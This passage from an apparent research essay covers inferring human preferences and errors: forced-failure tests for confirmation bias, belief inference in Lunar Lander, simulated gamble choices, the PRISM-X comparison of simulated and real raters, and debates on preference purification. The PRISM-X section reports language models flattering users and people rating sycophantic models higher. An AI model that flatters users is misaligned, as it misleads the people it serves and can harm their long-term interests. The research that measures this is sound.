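An observer who can interfere may learn more. Biechy and colleagues test this idea on confirmation bias, which they model as a tendency to read failures as successes. The tendency grows with the user's confidence in an option. In a simulation of four options with success rates of 50, 80, 60 and 30 percent, 1,824 of 4,000 biased users locked onto the first option, although two others were better. By round 1,000, biased users had given up 17 times as much reward as unbiased ones.

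The test makes one option fail every time the user picks it. An unbiased user soon abandons the option, while a biased user keeps coming back. In the strict version, the observer also makes the user stay with the option. After 16 forced failures, the user's next choice identified the right type 95 percent of the time. A gentler version lets users choose freely. It took 27 rounds to reach the same accuracy, but unbiased users had only 9.6 forced failures on average, because they stopped picking the failing option.

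These figures come from an extreme bias. Under the simulation's formula, a user who expected the option to succeed 83 percent of the time read 99.97 percent of its failures as successes. When the researchers reduced that misreading rate to about 89 percent, the gentler test didn't reach the same accuracy within 600 rounds. They also had a small language model play a user with the same level of confidence, and it reported only 35 percent of failures as successes, far below the rate at which the gentler test worked.

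Forced failures can leave a fixed distortion completely hidden. Suppose a user overlooks a quarter of all successes but never mistakes a failure for a success, so that v is 0. A forced failure looks like a failure to both this user and an unbiased one, so they react the same way and the observer learns nothing. If v is above 0, the two users react differently, but Biechy and colleagues haven't worked out how many failures an observer would need to tell them apart. They also leave open whether observation alone could reveal confirmation bias.

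The ethical problems are at least as serious. Biechy and colleagues write that 16 failures in a row would frustrate real users, destroy their trust or drive them away. A user who left out of annoyance would also look unbiased. Biechy and colleagues want a strict ban on fabricated outcomes, and would limit such studies to low-stakes settings where people have consented and can check the evidence. A user who stays may also be right. It is reasonable to keep going to a restaurant that has been good for years, even if someone secretly spoils the next few meals. An intervention can also be truthful, such as telling a person about a closer donut shop.

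### Giving people a known goal

A researcher can study people's errors without deceiving them by giving them a task whose goal is already known. Shah and colleagues' Algorithm 1 used known rewards to learn how simulated agents plan. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) used known rewards to infer what real people wrongly believe about a system they are controlling.

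Their method assumes that people act almost optimally in the world as they imagine it. Let T be the imagined rule for what each act leads to, and let Rᵢ be the known reward function of task i. The person then chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 and the values

Qᵢ(s, a) = E_T[Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γ · Vᵢ(s′)]

E_T averages over the next states s′ that the person expects, and Vᵢ(s′) is a smoothed version of the best Q-value available in s′. Each task has its own Q-values, but all tasks share one T. The program searches for the T that makes the person's actions across all tasks most probable.

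A single task would not be enough to infer what a player believes about the controls. If the player always steers toward the same landing pad, the program can explain every command by supposing that the player thinks any button leads straight there. With several pads, the same supposed belief has to explain flights in different directions. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that the player had, in effect, mixed up the buttons, so that the imagined result of each command had to be a state that some real command could reach. In simulations, this made the inferred beliefs more accurate when the player's actual beliefs were close to the truth.

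The inferred beliefs can then improve reward inference. In a simulated grid, standard IRL failed to learn what misguided users wanted because it assumed they knew how their moves worked. When given the users' beliefs, inferred from tasks with known rewards, the same method recovered accurate rewards in new tasks. Inferring beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage approach.

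Twelve people then played Lunar Lander with nine possible landing sites, each a separate task. They played as though gravity were weaker than it was, an error Hong and colleagues later saw in 10 players. The program inferred that they were imagining a slower game. To help them, it worked out where each command a player gave would have taken the lander in the imagined game, then chose the command that came closest to that result in the real one.

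With this help, players made significantly more successful landings and crashed significantly less often. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. But nobody could check the program's inferred beliefs against the players' real ones, so the improvement is only indirect evidence that its inferences were correct. The help also cut the lander's average speed by 30 percent, and the study compared it only with no help, so some of the benefit may have come just from the lower speed.

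To set part of the mix, a designer could use this method to measure many people's beliefs in tasks with known goals, then give the simulated demonstrators the same spread of errors. This relies on people making the same errors when their goals are unknown. It also covers only the kind of error the task brings out. Measuring the errors of people piloting a lunar lander, for example, wouldn't show how many students underestimate how long a paper will take.

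### What economists assume

Economists who infer preferences from behavior have a similar problem, and sometimes solve it the same way. Rawat and Rust describe research in which professional tennis players' serves were used to infer their beliefs about how serve direction affected their chance of winning a game. The researchers could infer these beliefs because they could safely assume that the players wanted to win.

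Without an assumption of this kind, the unknowns far outnumber the observations. Rawat and Rust calculate that in a world with 10 states and four actions, complete knowledge of a person's behavior gives 30 independent numbers, while the person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor involve 431 unknowns.

Economists often close much of the gap by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. In a training population, this would mean including no demonstrators with false beliefs. Another common assumption fixes the reward of one action in every state. For example, a study of people reading serialized fiction set the reward for giving up the story at zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, a model that fits past behavior perfectly may still mispredict what people would do under new conditions.

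### Correcting simulated choices with human ones

Instead of measuring each flaw separately, a designer can start with simulated behavior and adjust it until it resembles human behavior. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, did this for choices between gambles. Their simulated choices came from BEAST, a psychological model that starts with an estimate of each gamble's average payoff and adds four human tendencies:

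- expecting the worst outcome
- treating all outcomes as equally likely
- paying special attention to whether an outcome is a gain or a loss
- avoiding the gamble more likely to bring immediate regret

The researchers ran BEAST on about 100,000 artificial problems modeled on one prediction contest and 85,000 modeled on another. They trained neural networks to reproduce its predictions, then made small adjustments to the networks using human choices. The contests supplied only 90 and 210 problems with human data, too few for ordinary machine learning to do well from the raw descriptions of the gambles. The pretrained networks beat the best previous results in both contests. Pretraining also reduced errors on a much larger dataset that the researchers collected, with over 240,000 judgments on more than 13,000 problems.

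Ho and Griffiths describe a follow-up study that used choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles. When trained on all the data, a network with no psychological theory built in predicted people's choices better than any existing theory. A model that mixed several classic theories did equally well, and reached high accuracy with much less data. Psychological theory is therefore most useful when human data is scarce, as it usually is for preference learners.

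Bourgin and colleagues' networks predict what proportion of a group will choose each gamble, but different mixes of people can produce the same proportion. When 30 percent of raters had a length bias, the true answer won 69 percent of comparisons. It would also win 69 percent if all the raters were alike and each picked it with that probability. A designer could distinguish these populations by asking each rater two such questions. In the mixed population, 58 percent of raters would pick the true answer both times, compared with 48 percent in the uniform one. Records of each rater's choices can therefore contain information about the mix that group totals leave out.

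Most people turn down an even chance of winning or losing $100. A network can learn how many do, but the designer still has to decide whether those people are overreacting to the possible loss or simply dislike risk.

### Simulated raters and the people they imitate

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated raters with the people they were meant to represent. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries each talked to four language models without knowing which was which, then ranked them. GPT-4o, an older language model, then played each person, using a profile of their background, values and wishes for how AI should behave. In one version, the simulated person ranked the models after reading the real person's conversations, and in the other, after holding its own conversations with the models.

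As a group, the simulated people were very accurate. The overall scores they gave the four models had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 with those from real people, although the version that read real conversations reversed the top two. Individually, they were much less reliable:

| | Real people | Simulated, reading real conversations | Simulated, holding their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the person's top-ranked model | 69% | 40% | 32% |
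| Ranks the model in the first position best | 24% | 34% | 45% |
| Ranks the model in the last position best | 29% | 15% | 7% |

People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 69 percent of the time, while guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The profiles were two years old, but 92 percent of people agreed that their earlier description of what they wanted from AI still applied, so changing preferences are unlikely to explain much of the gap.

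Simulated people favored longer answers and sycophantic answers about as much as real people did, but they were influenced far more by a model's position on the list. Kirk and colleagues recommend random ordering, which turns this bias into noise.

Random ordering can't fix the ways simulated conversations differ from real ones. On a ten-point scale of sycophancy toward the model, real people averaged 1.2 and simulated people 3.4. Simulated people often brought up stock debates such as universal basic income, while only real people raised subjects such as abortion. The model tended to become more sycophantic in its next reply when a real person did, but less sycophantic when a simulated person did.

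The simulated people also resembled one another much more than real people do. This may be the most serious fault for a designer choosing a mix, because the match in overall rankings doesn't reveal it. A learner trained on such a population would see too little variety in what people want and how they express it. Kirk and colleagues note that their method was simple. Newer simulators, such as HumanLM (2026), train on real users' behavior and may do better.

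The experiment also shows that it is hard to establish what a real person prefers. People's ratings of the models and the prices they said they would pay agreed on a favorite 72 percent of the time. Their stated favorite was the model they spoke to first, or wrote to most, only about 30 to 39 percent of the time. People also rated more sycophantic models higher, even after the researchers controlled for length. Kirk and colleagues worry that sycophancy could harm users over months or years. Whether those ratings were mistakes depends on whether a person's verdict at the time or their longer-term interests should count, and collecting more ratings won't settle which one should.

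### Is impatience a flaw?

The same question arises for the person who sets out for the cafe but gives in at the door of the donut shop. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted rewards as what the person wants and the steep discounting as a flaw, so eating the donut is a mistake. A designer could instead treat the discounting as part of what the person wants, which would make eating the donut the correct choice. Both descriptions predict the same behavior, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, so even a designer who knew exactly how many people discount hyperbolically couldn't tell from that which description to use.

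Economists have argued about this for years, because they want to measure how well off people are but can't simply trust inconsistent choices. A common approach is to treat the inconsistencies as mistakes and reconstruct what each person would have preferred without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this approach *preference purification* and examine it in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*.

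Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein make the best-known case for it. They argue that people often make choices they would have avoided with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and complete self-control, and that helping people avoid those choices would make them better off "as judged by themselves". They also argue that neutrality is impossible. Customers in a cafeteria take more of whatever is displayed prominently, and the director has to put something in front, so there is no fact about what the customers would choose on their own. The designer of a training population is in a similar position, since every population has some mix of flaws, even if the share of each flaw is zero.

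The argument is most convincing for false beliefs. Someone who walks around a cupboard that isn't there would presumably cross the rug if they learned of their mistake, and would be glad to know.

Infante and colleagues object that preference purification assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its choices. Economists study the shell in detail but take the inner agent's rationality for granted. If no such agent exists, there may be no fact about what it would have chosen.

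One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students received a mug and named their selling price for it, and others chose between a mug and various sums of money. The median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. Already holding a mug is a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

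In an example closer to the donut shop, workers chose a free snack that they would receive a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. The time of day when they chose is a poor reason to want a different snack next week, but this doesn't make the unhealthy choice the mistaken one. Asking people well in advance is also an unreliable way to learn their true preferences, because their answers can depend on how hungry they are when asked.

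Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. For example, energy companies sell the same product at different and often complicated prices, and many customers fail to choose the cheapest. Price ranks these options independently of the customer's perceptions, but there is no similar ranking for an apple and a Mars bar.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends a version of purification that doesn't assume an inner agent with flawless reasoning. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how well a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Purification can then mean working out what the person's preferences would be if they were coherent. This answers the objection about psychology, but coherence alone can't determine the mug's value, because it would be coherent to value it at $3.12 in both situations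 or at $7.12 in both.

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the disagreement to a choice between two principles. Consumer sovereignty treats people's choices as authoritative. Normative context-independence requires that what is better for a person stays the same when only the context changes. If the students' choices always count, the mug's value depends on how the experimenter presents it, so keeping its value the same means overruling at least one group's choices. A designer who labels simulated choices as mistakes is making the same decision.

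Another response separates measurement from intervention. The philosopher Daniel Hausman supports purification as a way to measure welfare, but has serious reservations about using it to steer people. *'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), a reply to Hausman, acknowledges that he doesn't fully endorse the approach it criticizes. A preference learner can make the same separation. If an assistant infers that someone would rather eat at the cafe, it could offer a reminder without preventing them from going to the donut shop.

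Thoma (2020) considers the critique powerful, but asks how economists can measure the welfare of people with inconsistent choices without being paternalistic. Designers of training populations can partly avoid this difficulty by treating different flaws differently. They can often test for a false belief by seeing whether people change course once they know the truth, and they can compare prices for an energy bill. Impatience has no comparable test, so it makes sense to train the learner to report the discounting separately from the rewards. An assistant could then tell the person that they seem to prefer the cafe when they are at home but the donut when they are at the door, and ask which preference it should follow.

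If the designer decides that the plan made at home should win, they can defend that choice as better for the person's welfare without calling the donut a mistake. Infante and colleagues give the example of a parent who limits how much chocolate a two-year-old eats. The parent is acting for the child's good, but the child does want the chocolate and would enjoy it.
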